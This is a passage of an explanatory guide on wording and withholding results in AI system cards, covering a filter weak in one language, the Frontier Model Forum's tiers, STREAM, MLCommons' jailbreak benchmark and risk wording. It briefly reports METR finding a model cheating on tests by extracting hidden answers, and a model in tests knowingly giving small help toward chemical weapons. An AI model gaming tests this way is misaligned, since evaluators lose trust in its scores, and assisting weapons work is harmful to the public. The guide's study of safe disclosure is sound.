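Whether the second or third row applies, 38 successes or 114, depends on the repair time. Arora and colleagues' result would put it well under the break-even point. If the chance of a repair stayed constant from day to day, multiplying that chance by two and a half would cut an average wait of three months to 1.2. But they studied companies under pressure from outsiders who had found a flaw. In Passage C the developer found the gap itself, so its engineers can start work before the system card is published. Publicity would speed them up only if managers had neglected the problem and embarrassment changed their minds, or if speakers of the second language sent in useful test requests.

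The private route is therefore best, with 27 successful attempts. It has the lower number of attempts and the faster repair, and readers still get the figure eventually. It resembles normal practice in software. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found that vendors released a fix before disclosing the flaw in 242 cases, about 78% of those studied.

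The private route beats immediate publication with a one-month repair only if the engineers finish within about six weeks (200 ÷ 140 = 1.43 months). Software vendors often take longer. Mosk examined flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, had reported privately to vendors. Among flaws reported before April 2026, 13 large technology organisations had fixed 28% within 90 days, and other vendors 35%. These figures are probably too high, because they cover only flaws that the vendors eventually fixed. A developer that says it is handling a gap privately may be doing very little about it, which is why software researchers set vendors a deadline. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* treats the length of the deadline as a way to influence how quickly and how well vendors write patches. The developer in the example can set itself a deadline,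 and the reviewer can refuse to approve the omission without one.

The table's totals are also based on a perfect repair. If the improved filter still missed 3% of requests, the same share it misses in English, and publication kept attempts at 200 a month, another 12 would get through in the remaining two months. The totals for the one-month repairs would rise from 38 to 50 and from 27 to 39, but the options would stay in the same order.

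### When the average misleads

The calculation gives every successful attempt the same weight. This is reasonable for fraud, but not if the same filter also blocks requests about biological weapons. Fraud involves many attempts that each do limited harm, and the developer can correct its estimates using last month's results.

Suppose that one group with a laboratory and trained staff had not considered using the model, and that it tries the second language after reading Passage C. Attempts rise from 200 to 201 a month. If the developer still completes the repair in one month, the total stays at about 38 fraudulent messages instead of 80. The developer has prevented 42 fraudulent messages but has accepted a small chance of an epidemic. The early repair may not reduce that chance, because the group needs to succeed only once, perhaps in the first week, and would still have the answer after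 the repair.

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that the consequences of disclosure grow with the potential harm. A reviewer could account for this by multiplying each harm by its probability, but the probability is hard to estimate. If an attack would kill 100,000 people and the group's success has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to such an attack, the expected toll is 10 deaths. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is 0.1. Past cases can't show which estimate is more accurate, and the decision could depend on which one the reviewer uses. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more damage than overestimating it.

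Lewis and colleagues suggest considering the scenario of greatest concern instead. For the botulinum toxin, this was a new weapon of terror. Past weapons programmes had struggled to spread even very lethal toxins, and a terrorist group would have needed considerable expertise to use the sequence, so the balance favoured at least limited disclosure. For mousepox, the worst case was a deliberate release of smallpox that could defeat the vaccine. This would threaten civilisation, and the mousepox paper supplied a larger part of what an attacker would need. Lewis and colleagues think the reasons for publishing the mousepox result therefore had to be stronger, though they don't conclude that the researchers should have kept it secret.

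The worst case has to be realistic, or a reviewer could link almost any sentence to a catastrophe. The reviewer should be able to describe an attacker who plausibly has everything else the attack requires, and say what the passage would add. Lewis and colleagues compare this to a puzzle, in which the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous to publish. Naming a language in which a model's safeguards fail adds little if the attacker would still lack materials, equipment and practical experience, but a great deal if a capable group needs only that detail to get detailed expert help from the model.

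If the reviewer judges a disclosure by its worst realistic harm, preventing fraud no longer justifies a small increase in the chance of an epidemic, and a promise of quick repair is not enough. Before publishing, the developer should finish the repair, test it, and make sure no copy of the model with the old filter remains in use. Secrecy also has a worst case, because a capable group can exploit the same gap in another developer's filter if nobody warns that developer. The reviewer should therefore make sure the other developer hears about the gap privately.

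The filter missed 19 requests in the second language, and the reviewer of Passage C therefore needs a breakdown of them by subject, which the draft lacks. If all of them concerned fraud, the table is a fair guide to whether to publish. If even two or three concerned biological weapons, the developer should apply the stricter test to those and withhold anything that would identify the language, even if the table favours publication.

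## Withholding part of a result without misleading readers

After the reviewer keeps the testers' tools in Passage B and the weak language in Passage C out of the public system card, the remaining text still has to give readers an accurate impression. The card can say that a filter "is less effective in some languages", which tells readers less than the developer knows but nothing false. If it says only that the filter flags 95% of test requests, the figure is correct, but readers will probably assume that the filter works about equally well in every language.

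Developers can hold back detail in several ways, and often combine them. Tiered disclosure gives the public, trusted experts and governments different amounts of detail. A sanitised example shows what a test was like without its dangerous parts, such as the name of a virus. A pooled figure covers several models, languages or subjects at once. A delay keeps a detail private until the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. With an attestation, an independent party sees the withheld material and publishes its judgement. Pooled figures and sanitised examples are the most likely to mislead honest readers because they can look complete, whereas readers can see a marked gap and allow for it.

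### Sorting information by recipient

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for AI developers, would limit who receives each kind of information. Only governments would receive information about how a company builds and deploys its models, such as its training data and techniques. Governments, independent experts and other developers would receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own, which gives companies a reason to take part.

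The division mainly protects commercial secrets from competitors. For dangerous information, Kolt and colleagues rely on choosing recipients carefully. Government bodies would need good security, technical competence, independence and the ability to act on what they learn. A developer could tell only some of them about a dangerous ability. Kolt and colleagues still list interception by attackers and misuse by recipients among the proposal's unsolved problems.

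Under this scheme, competitors would probably receive the method in Passage B. In biology, for example, they receive information about the tools and further training that testers used. But only governments receive training techniques in general, and the proposal acknowledges that the two categories overlap. It also doesn't cover disclosure to the public, so the reviewer can't use it to decide what to put in a system card.

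### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief dated 18 March 2025 from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts information by how dangerous it would be to share. Its starting point is that information should reach a wider group only when there is high confidence that it won't create an information or attention hazard.

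| Tier | Who receives it | Items that normally stay in the tier | Items whose tier can depend on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Research question, scientific field, outline of the test, participants' backgrounds, methods and results for public benchmarks, limitations | Models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and key suppliers | Detailed test methods | Full threat models, detailed interpretation of results, elicitation |
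| 3 | Those responsible for protecting the model, such as its developer and sometimes government agencies | Training data used to improve test performance, private test sets | Specific weaknesses of a model |

A model's accuracy and its general risk level, before and after safeguards, would normally be public. Those results could be too sensitive to publish if the test confirmed a new biological threat or revealed a weakness that attackers could exploit. The Frontier Model Forum suggests keeping the specific weakness private until the developer has fixed it or a preset time, such as 12 months, has passed. Meanwhile, a trusted network could be told that some model has a weakness, without being told which model or how to exploit it.

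The Forum's advice is less clear about models that people can already use. In one place, it recommends naming such a model because outside security experts could then help reduce the danger. In another, it advises against naming any model with a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A developer can't follow the second recommendation literally in a system card, which has the model's name on the cover, so it can only withhold the weakness.

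The Frontier Model Forum intended to refine the tiers, but its *Publications* page listed no later version in September 2026. The reviewer of Passage C should also consult a newer brief listed there, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026).

One form of the "trusted network" already exists. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* page, member companies signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, including ways around safeguards. The invented developer could use a channel like this to warn others that their filters might have the same gap. Developers outside the Forum would need to hear about the gap another way.

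### Elicitation and claims that a model can't do something

The Forum's members and advisers disagreed about whether developers should publish the details of elicitation, which the brief calls "model enhancements". Many experts favored publication because readers need the details to interpret a score and other researchers need them to reproduce it. Others worried that the details would help people misuse models and draw attention to dangerous abilities. Without a consensus for publication, the Forum put elicitation in Tier 2. A note in the brief suggests a compromise, in which the public learns how many hours the testers spent or their general approach, such as giving the model tools. The main list, however, puts even "high-level" enhancements in Tier 2.

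Some experts also told the Forum that a developer should be more open about everything when it claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. They reasoned that publishing is less hazardous if the ability is absent, and that outsiders need more information to check the claim. The first reason assumes that the claim is correct. Even if it is, an elicitation method that fails on this model may work on a stronger one.

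The second reason is better, because a low score may only reflect weak elicitation. Suppose the invented developer had reported 6 of 40 and concluded that its model was below the danger threshold, without mentioning that better tools raised the score to 12. The reported score would be accurate, but it would not support the conclusion. A developer that claims its model lacks a dangerous capability should therefore describe in detail how hard it tried to elicit that capability, even if it withholds the exact prompts.

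Conversely, the Forum's approach implies that when a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall risk level. This is sensible for each model individually, but the public then learns least about the models that should worry it most. Independent attestation is therefore most valuable for those models.

### What STREAM asks for

The Forum started from what is safe to publish. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, started from what outsiders need in order to judge a result. Their standard covers benchmark tests, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks, on chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

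- how the test relates to a threat, with an example question
- how the developer built and graded the test
- which version of the model it tested, with which safeguards and what elicitation
- the results, with their uncertainty
- a comparison with human experts or another reference point
- how the developer reached its conclusions, including what evidence would have changed them

A report earns half a point on a criterion for giving the minimum information and a full point for giving all or most of the rest. The required information has to be in the report itself, so a reference to another paper doesn't count. The standard measures only the quality of reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can score well if it lets readers see the flaws.

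McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid asking for dangerous information and marked several places where it might arise. The first is their example question, an invented item about modifying a pathogen, from which they removed the pathogen's name, the trait and the steps. The answer still shows the number of steps and their approximate length in words, and they note that the question is of about average difficulty. This lets readers see how demanding the task is without learning how to do it.

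The Forum also recommends including a redacted example and making clear that it is low-risk. This could mislead readers if the developer chose a harmless question from a much more dangerous test. STREAM addresses this by requiring the developer to state whether the example is representative and, if not, how it differs.

The other places they marked concern ways around safeguards and the details of elicitation. A developer may omit methods that would help attackers get past safeguards if it shares them with at least one third party. If showing that its elicitation was thorough would require revealing sensitive details, it should obtain an attestation instead. In general, the report must confirm that the developer gave the specific information withheld to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party must provide a statement about it. Developers may do the same for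 other information they reasonably think would be harmful to publish.

### Where the two schemes conflict

STREAM asks for several things that the Forum would keep from the public:

| Subject | STREAM's criteria | The Forum's tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Type of attacker, type of weapon and the AI ability that would help; for full marks, why the test is relevant | Full threat models go to trusted networks |
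| Elicitation | Prompting, tools and number of attempts; for full marks, much more detail, with example prompts if possible | Trusted networks, with hours or general principles possibly public |
| Data for further training | For full marks, a description of the data set or the method | Specifics stay private, even from trusted networks |
| Interpretation | How much each test contributed, and what would have changed the conclusion | Detailed interpretation goes to trusted networks |

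The conflict over threat models may be small, since one sentence about the kind of attacker is far from a full specification. It is greatest over training data, because a data set that made one model better at a dangerous test could do the same for someone else's model. Even then, an author can usually satisfy both schemes by publishing a general description, giving the details to a government institute and printing the institute's statement. The Forum allows government agencies to receive private information where appropriate.

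With this solution, a report could earn high marks while telling the public very little. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) graded reports by STREAM's rule, which counts an omitted detail as reported if the developer left it out as sensitive and a third party attested to it. The score of a report that omitted many such details would be accurate only in the sense that someone had seen the evidence.

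Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. None printed an example question, described elicitation in full or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. The graders had helped write STREAM, which was published after the reports, but they invited the companies to challenge the results. The findings may not describe current reports.

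Safety can't explain some of the omissions. The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When the researchers added human scores that other teams had already published, the model appeared to beat the experts on three tests and roughly match them on the other three. One comparison was imperfect because the humans had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, leaving out scores that were already public kept nothing from attackers and made the results much harder to understand.

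In OpenAI's o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that required picking one correct answer, so there appeared to be no progress. When the test's designers later required the models to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. This wasn't concealment, because OpenAI had disclosed the easier format and the designers recommended the harder one only after the report came out. Still, an author should explain what a test format might hide, and here that explanation would have been harmless to publish.

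### MLCommons' disclosure policy

MLCommons, which runs shared benchmarks for AI systems, tested how well eight models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. It had to decide what to publish about named models, and Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) explain the decision in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. People can download all eight models, so their developers can't repair every copy.

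For each model, MLCommons published an overall grade and a measure of how much its safety declined under attack. It also published results for each type of harm, such as indiscriminate weapons, and each type of attack, but only pooled across the models. It published its scoring rules and the measured error rates of its automatic grader, but withheld the attack prompts, the code that produced them, and parts of the grader. It keeps the complete records for authorised auditors and researchers, and a member organisation has reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks.

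Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged the material by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. They considered, among other things, how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether the content had any lawful use, and whether attackers lacked information or physical materials. They expect never to publish weapons results in more detail than the pooled figures. Those results were sensitive partly because attackers are held back by a lack of specialised knowledge.

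MLCommons has a different plan for results on child sexual exploitation. Although this content has no lawful purpose, MLCommons expects to publish how individual models performed, because child-safety experts advised that organisations responding to such abuse would benefit from knowing. Different people can act on the results for different subjects, so a single rule for all sensitive subjects would have served some of them badly.

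MLCommons also adopted a member organisation's suggestion to publish a named model's results for a type of harm only with margins of error. Version 1.0 of the benchmark couldn't meet this condition. Its automatic grader made more errors than MLCommons wanted and gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so any margin would have covered chance variation in the test but not the grader's mistakes. The test also started from only 24 requests for each type of harm. If a model failed half of 24 unrelated requests, the usual 95% margin would be about 20 percentage points either way. Rewriting the same 24 requests with many jailbreaks produces more responses, but they are not independent evidence.

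The condition protects more than the reputation of a model's developer. A wrong figure might lead customers to choose a weak model, or lead attackers to target a model wrongly labelled weak, whose developer would then suffer attacks as well as bad publicity. A notice should make clear whether a figure is withheld because it is inaccurate or because it is dangerous, since a larger test can correct an inaccurate figure but doesn't make a dangerous one safer to publish.

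MLCommons also withheld the prompts because developers could train models on them to score well without making the models safer. This problem applies to any benchmark, including a test of arithmetic. MLCommons's concern that published prompts would make misuse easier is plausible, but its policy cites no case in which someone misused a published benchmark.

### Rewriting Passage B

A notice that the developer has removed its tools and prompts, with the reason, would probably satisfy the law. It would not let readers judge whether 12 of 40 was a serious attempt at the model's best. For that, they need to know a few things that would hardly help an attacker:

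> "With ordinary prompting, the model completed 6 of the 40 exercises. With tools and prompts that our testers developed over about 400 hours, it completed 12. The last 100 hours produced no further successes. The model had one attempt at each exercise. The previous model completed 5 with the same tools and prompts, which we developed for the new model. We have left the tools and prompts out of this report because they could help people get similar results from other models and because they are commercially valuable to us. An outside evaluator has examined them, and its statement follows this section."

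The hours, attempts and evaluator are invented, like the rest of the draft, and a real developer could include such sentences only if they were true. Each sentence prevents a particular misunderstanding. The number of attempts matters because a model with a 20% chance of completing an exercise has about a 67% chance of completing it at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵), so a best-of-five score would look much better than a single-attempt score. The sentence about the last 100 hours suggests that the testers had got most of what this approach could achieve, though someone with a different approach might do better.

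Readers could easily overlook the admission that the testers developed the tools for the new model. Tools designed for one model may suit another badly, so the real improvement from 5 to 12 could be smaller than it appears, even though both models had the same tools. An author could also describe a sanitised exercise in a sentence, for example by explaining that the model starts with an ordinary user's account on a simulated office network and has to reach a protected file. STREAM and the Forum's tiers were written for biology, but McCaslin and colleagues expected their approach to extend to cybersecurity fairly easily.

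Outside researchers lose the most from this version, because they can't repeat the test or look for mistakes in the tools. Other developers lose a method that might have revealed hidden abilities in their own models, unless the publishing developer shares it through a trusted network. Customers lose almost nothing, since they wouldn't run the exercises anyway. Attackers lose the method but still learn that better tools doubled the score, which might encourage them to build their own. The developer could remove that hint by leaving out the 6, but then readers couldn't tell how much the result depended on elicitation. The developer should keep the 6, because many public demonstrations have already shown that tools improve AI models, so the hint helps attackers little.

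### Rewriting Passage C

The filter's pooled figure of 95.4% is misleading as well as incomplete, because it depends on the mix of test requests. With equal numbers of requests in each language, it would have been 89%. Neither figure describes what any user will experience. MLCommons' pooled weapons results are less misleading because readers can see that they cover eight models and won't mistake them for one model's result.

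The developer can instead publish the lowest rate without naming the language. "At least 81% in every language tested" is true, and it warns readers that protection may be much weaker than the English result suggests. Used alone, however, it has two faults. It sounds like a guarantee, although the 81% comes from only 100 requests. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 ÷ 100), or about 8 percentage points either way. "Every language tested" also suggests a broad test, when the developer tested only two. A better version would be:

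> "We tested the filter in two of the 40 languages the model supports, and it flagged at least 81% of misuse requests in each. The lower rate is based on 100 requests, so the true rate for similar requests could be about 8 percentage points higher or lower. We are withholding the rates for individual languages until we have improved the filter, and will publish an update on this work by 1 March."

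The margin covers only chance variation. It doesn't account for attackers who write cleverer requests than the testers did, or for the 38 untested languages, in which the filter may do worse.

| Reader | Original Passage C | "95.4%" | "At least 81%", with the size of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who uses the second language | Knows that the filter is weaker there | Wrongly assumes good protection | Knows that protection may be weak, but not whether this applies to them |
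| Business serving customers in that language | Can add its own checks | Sees no reason to add any | Has a reason to test the filter or ask the developer |
| Outside researcher | Can compare the two languages | Can't tell that they differ | Can judge the weakest result, but can't study its cause |
| Attacker | Knows which language to try | Learns of no particular gap | Knows that a weaker language may exist, and has to look for it |

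The safer version mostly disadvantages people who use the second language, so the developer should reduce that harm where it can. It could tell business customers who use the language privately, under a confidentiality agreement, and help them add checks. It can't tell millions of individual users without in effect publishing which language it is. Those users have to wait for the repair, which is a good reason to make it quickly.

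The promised date is for an update because a fixed date for disclosing the language could force the developer to expose an unrepaired filter. The Forum's suggestion of disclosing a weakness after a preset time, such as 12 months, has the same problem. It suits a weakness that stops mattering as people move to newer models, but not one that attackers could still use, especially if some of the missed requests concerned biological weapons. Promising an update still puts some pressure on the developer, which would have to admit publicly if it hadn't finished the repair.

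Before approving this wording, the reviewer should search the rest of the card for anything that identifies the language. A table of translation scores, an example in a footnote or an acknowledgment of a translation company could reveal it. If the model supports only two languages, the developer can't mention language at all, and users of the second language won't get even the general warning.

The reviewer should also check whether 81% is the lowest rate that matters. Suppose that 30 of the 100 requests in the second language were about fraud, and that the filter missed 15 of those 30. The filter would still have flagged 81% of requests in that language, but only 50% of those about fraud. "At least 81% in every language tested" would still be true, but it would mislead a bank just as 95.4% misleads a speaker of the second language. In that case the developer should also disclose that the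 rate is lower for some subjects. Naming fraud would help the bank more, but would also tell fraudsters that the filter is weaker against fraud.

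## Wording results so that they are hard to quote misleadingly

The reviewer has decided what to leave out of the invented system card, but people can still mislead others with what stays in. A hurried journalist, a salesperson or a criminal may quote only one sentence or part of one, so the reviewer needs to consider how each sentence reads on its own.

### Opposite quotations from one result

In Passage A, the new model completed 12 of the 40 exercises and its predecessor completed 5, so a headline could accurately say that its hacking score has "more than doubled" or that it "fails 70% of exercises". The first headline leaves out that most attempts failed, the second leaves out the improvement, and neither mentions the practice targets or the missing safeguards. Someone selling a hacking tool would quote the first, and someone calming a customer would quote the second.

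Real results can be split in the same way. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked without guidance on tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

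A company could quote the trial as proof that AI does not help novices make viruses, and a campaigner could quote it as proof that AI makes them 40% more successful. Both would overstate the result. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so its failure to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. The interval around 1.4 is also wide enough to include a harmful effect. The date also matters because the participants used models from the summer of 2025. Those models had no safety filters switched on, but Hong and colleagues still warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

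METR (2026) obtained three estimates of the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from one test. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave 11.3 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, which is beyond what the test can measure reliably. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

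METR attached a scoring rule to each figure, and at least some journalists reported the rules too. R&D World printed all three figures with METR's disclaimer, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explained the scoring behind the lowest and the highest. eWeek put the condition in its headline, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). Three articles are a small sample, and the cheating was newsworthy, which gave the journalists a reason to explain it that they would not have for most conditions.

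### What journalists keep

Health research offers better evidence of how claims change on their way into the news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. The study covered three kinds of exaggeration, which were advice that went further than the paper's, claims of cause and effect based on correlations, and conclusions about people drawn from animal research. Each kind appeared in at least a third of the relevant press releases.

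| Kind of exaggeration | News stories that exaggerated when the press release did | News stories that exaggerated when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 81% | 18% |
| From animals to people | 86% | 10% |

The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, but the differences are large. Press offices also gained little by exaggerating, because exaggerated releases did not clearly attract more coverage. A follow-up, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), added press releases from scientific journals. Releases with caveats received as much coverage as those without, and the odds that a news story included a caveat were more than nine times higher if the release had one.

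The same group then ran a randomised trial with nine press offices (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019, *Claims of causality in health news*). They suggested changes to most of 312 press releases. Some suggestions reworded the headline and main claim to match the strength of the evidence, and others added an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. The press offices didn't always accept the changes, which weakened the comparison. When the releases were compared by assigned group, whether or not the changes were accepted, the differences were small. 56% of news headlines matched the evidence after a suggested rewording, compared with 52% otherwise, and 15% of stories carried a caveat when one was suggested, compared with 10% otherwise. Chance could explain the difference in caveats.

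The differences were larger when the researchers compared press releases by what they contained. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release did, and 32% when it did not. This comparison is no longer randomized, and press officers may have accepted cautious wording more readily for some stories than for others. The researchers found no sign that caution reduced coverage.

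When a press release included an explicit caveat about cause and effect, only about 20% of the news stories included one. Cautious wording in the main claim carried over more often, with 67% of news claims matching the evidence when the release's own claim did. The two percentages measure different things, but they suggest that system card authors should build a limit into the claim instead of adding it afterwards.

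Publicity may also improve authors' habits. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that the share of press releases that overstated cause and effect fell from 28% to 13% in the year after the 2014 study came out. They cautioned that something else might explain the fall.

These studies closely match the situation of journalists who cover a system card, but they are much weaker evidence about hostile readers, because the journalists in them had no wish to deceive anyone. A fraudster who wants to quote the number 12 will cut the caveat wherever the author puts it. Better wording can still reduce the number of honest people who repeat the distorted version, such as security companies that describe a criminal's advertisement. It can also force the fraudster to change the sentence instead of shortening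 it, which lets the developer call the quotation false. Both benefits are inferences that the studies did not test.

### How "heinous crimes" reached the headlines

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, repeated a list of findings from the model's system card, which Anthropic had published by 6 February. One finding was that the model was more susceptible to misuse in new tests in which it operated a computer through the screen, in some cases "knowingly supporting—in small ways—efforts toward chemical weapon development and other heinous crimes".

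On 11 February the phrase appeared in an Axios headline, *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). The article quoted the whole sentence, including "in small ways", and mentioned the computer-use setting. But it reported that Anthropic considered the risk "low, but not negligible", when Anthropic's rating was "very low but not negligible". The rating also did not cover the misuse in the headline, because Anthropic had limited the report to harm that a model causes mostly by its own actions and excluded cases in which people's harmful intentions play a central role. Axios explained this scope just before giving the rating, but a reader who started from the headline could easily take "low" as the chance that someone will use Claude for a heinous crime.

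NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* went further, referring in its opening paragraph to instances in which the AI "assisted in developing chemical weapons". This makes small contributions in a test sound like a real weapons project. NDTV quoted the original sentence in full in the next paragraph and gave the correct rating later, so a patient reader could work out what had happened.

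Neither outlet invented anything, and "heinous crimes" was Anthropic's wording. It is the most vivid phrase in a long list of findings, and its qualifiers sit between dashes, so an editor can cut them and leave a grammatical sentence. A plainer version might read, "In tests in which it operated a computer, the model gave minor help with requests related to chemical weapons." Here "minor" directly modifies "help", and there is no dramatic phrase to quote. A better version would also explain what the help consisted of, as far as that is safe, because "minor" is still the developer's judgement.

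Anthropic's risk ratings have been hard to follow. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". A table in the executive summary of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated four kinds of catastrophic risk. Three were "very low", two of them with the words "but not negligible". The fourth, the creation of new chemical or biological weapons, was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The sentence after the table stated that "risks are low" for all four, which left out the uncertainty about weapons, where it mattered most. The summary had no scale explaining how "low" differs from "very low".

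In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Three days later, Anthropic revised the introduction to clarify that one passage covered only the kinds of failure it had found in that model, not all future alignment risks. People who had already copied the earlier wording would not have seen the correction.

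Anthropic's August risk report raised its risk rating from very low to "low". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, thezvi, 2026) quotes a passage that gives increased uncertainty as the reason, which the incidents may have caused. The passage also contains the words "we assess risk to be only low". Anthropic meant that it could no longer call the risk very low, but the words sound reassuring when quoted alone.

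### Putting the condition in the sentence

These examples suggest several rules for the invented card, and the reviewer can test each by trying to misquote the result.

Passage A already has its condition in the same sentence as the number: "With safeguards off, the model completed 12 of 40 network-attack exercises." But a quoter can lose the condition just by starting at "the model completed", without even needing an ellipsis. It is safer to make the condition part of the subject:

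> "A test version of the model without safeguards completed 12 of 40 practice network attacks."

A seller can still quote "completed 12 of 40 practice network attacks", but the quote includes the failures and the word "practice", so it makes a poor advertisement. To claim that his product achieved the result, he has to supply a different subject, which makes the claim false. The rule works less well against an extortionist, who can paraphrase the sentence and rely on a frightened recipient not to look it up.

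The sentence should also avoid "more than doubled", because a multiple is easy to remember and easy to quote without the numbers behind it. The phrase would be equally true if the models had completed 5 and 12 exercises out of 4,000.

### Reporting results with and without safeguards

Readers of the new sentence still don't know what the product can do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish results both with and without safeguards, because either alone can mislead. Tests without safeguards estimate what an attacker could do after getting past them or stealing the model, while tests with safeguards show whether they work. The paper describes four combinations of these results.

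| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What Bowen and colleagues conclude | How one result alone could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | Probably safe, even for download | Little danger of a false impression |
| No dangerous ability | Often complies | May be safe to release, but later models need better safeguards | The compliance makes a harmless model look dangerous |
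| Dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | May be safe as a restricted online service, but not for download | The ability makes the product look worse than it is, and the refusals hide what a successful attacker would gain |
| Dangerous ability | Often complies | Needs stronger safeguards before any release | Either result leaves out half of the problem |

A review of companies' reports up to early 2025 found that few covered models both with and without safeguards. Google's evaluations of dangerous capabilities in Gemini 1.5 used only the version with safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version without specifying how often it refused, and models that Meta tested "without guardrails" still refused some requests. OpenAI's card for its o1 model was the best example of a full comparison. These practices may have changed since, but the unclear labels show that reports need to explain what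 "without safeguards" means.

Suppose that the invented developer repeats the 40 exercises with the safeguards on and the model completes one. The card could then read:

> "A test version of the model without safeguards completed 12 of 40 practice network attacks. The version that customers use completed 1."

A propagandist who reports that the company sells a machine for attacking networks would now have to ignore the next sentence. But the second figure makes a new misquotation possible. A salesperson could claim that the safeguards "stop 92% of attacks", since they prevented 11 of the 12 successes. That figure is correct for the testers' attempts, but real attackers may try harder or more cleverly. Bowen and colleagues point out that results with safeguards on can show only the least harm an attacker might do, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. The card should therefore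 give the hours the testers spent trying to get past the safeguards, as it does for elicitation.

Publishing the second figure can also be unsafe. If the model had completed 9 exercises with its safeguards on, attackers would learn from the sentence that the safeguards are weak. The developer would then need to improve the safeguards before release, because better wording would not solve the problem.

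### Baselines and intervals

Readers need a baseline to judge whether 12 completed exercises is a lot, but the choice of baseline can slant the result. Compared with the previous model's 5, a score of 12 suggests rapid progress. If professional testers had completed 35 of the same exercises, it would suggest that the model is still far behind. An author who has both baselines should publish both. An author who has only one should say what is missing, because a rise from 5 to 12 does not show how the model compares with a person.

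The interval shows how much chance could have affected the score. For 12 successes in 40 attempts, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) runs from about 18% to 45%. For the ratio of 2.4, the usual calculation for two separate groups gives about 0.9 to 6.2, so "more than doubled" is uncertain. But both models attempted the same exercises, so the developer can compare them exercise by exercise. If the new model completed the same 5 as its predecessor plus 7 others, all seven differences favour the new model. If the models were equally good, all seven would favour the same one only about 1 time in 64 (2 × 0.5⁷). That overlap would make the evidence of improvement fairly convincing, and publishing it doesn't help attackers.

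Hostile readers will drop the confidence interval first when they quote a result, so it protects mostly against honest mistakes, such as a customer switching suppliers because one model scored 12 and another 14. Neither the interval nor any other calculation can show whether the 40 exercises resemble real networks.

### Defining "low"

Passage D, "We judge the risk of misuse to be low", lacks a version and a date. It also doesn't specify the kind of misuse or what the risk is being compared with. In its February report, for instance, Anthropic aimed to assess both the risk its models add to the risk from other developers and the risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. A model could be low-risk on one measure but not on the other.

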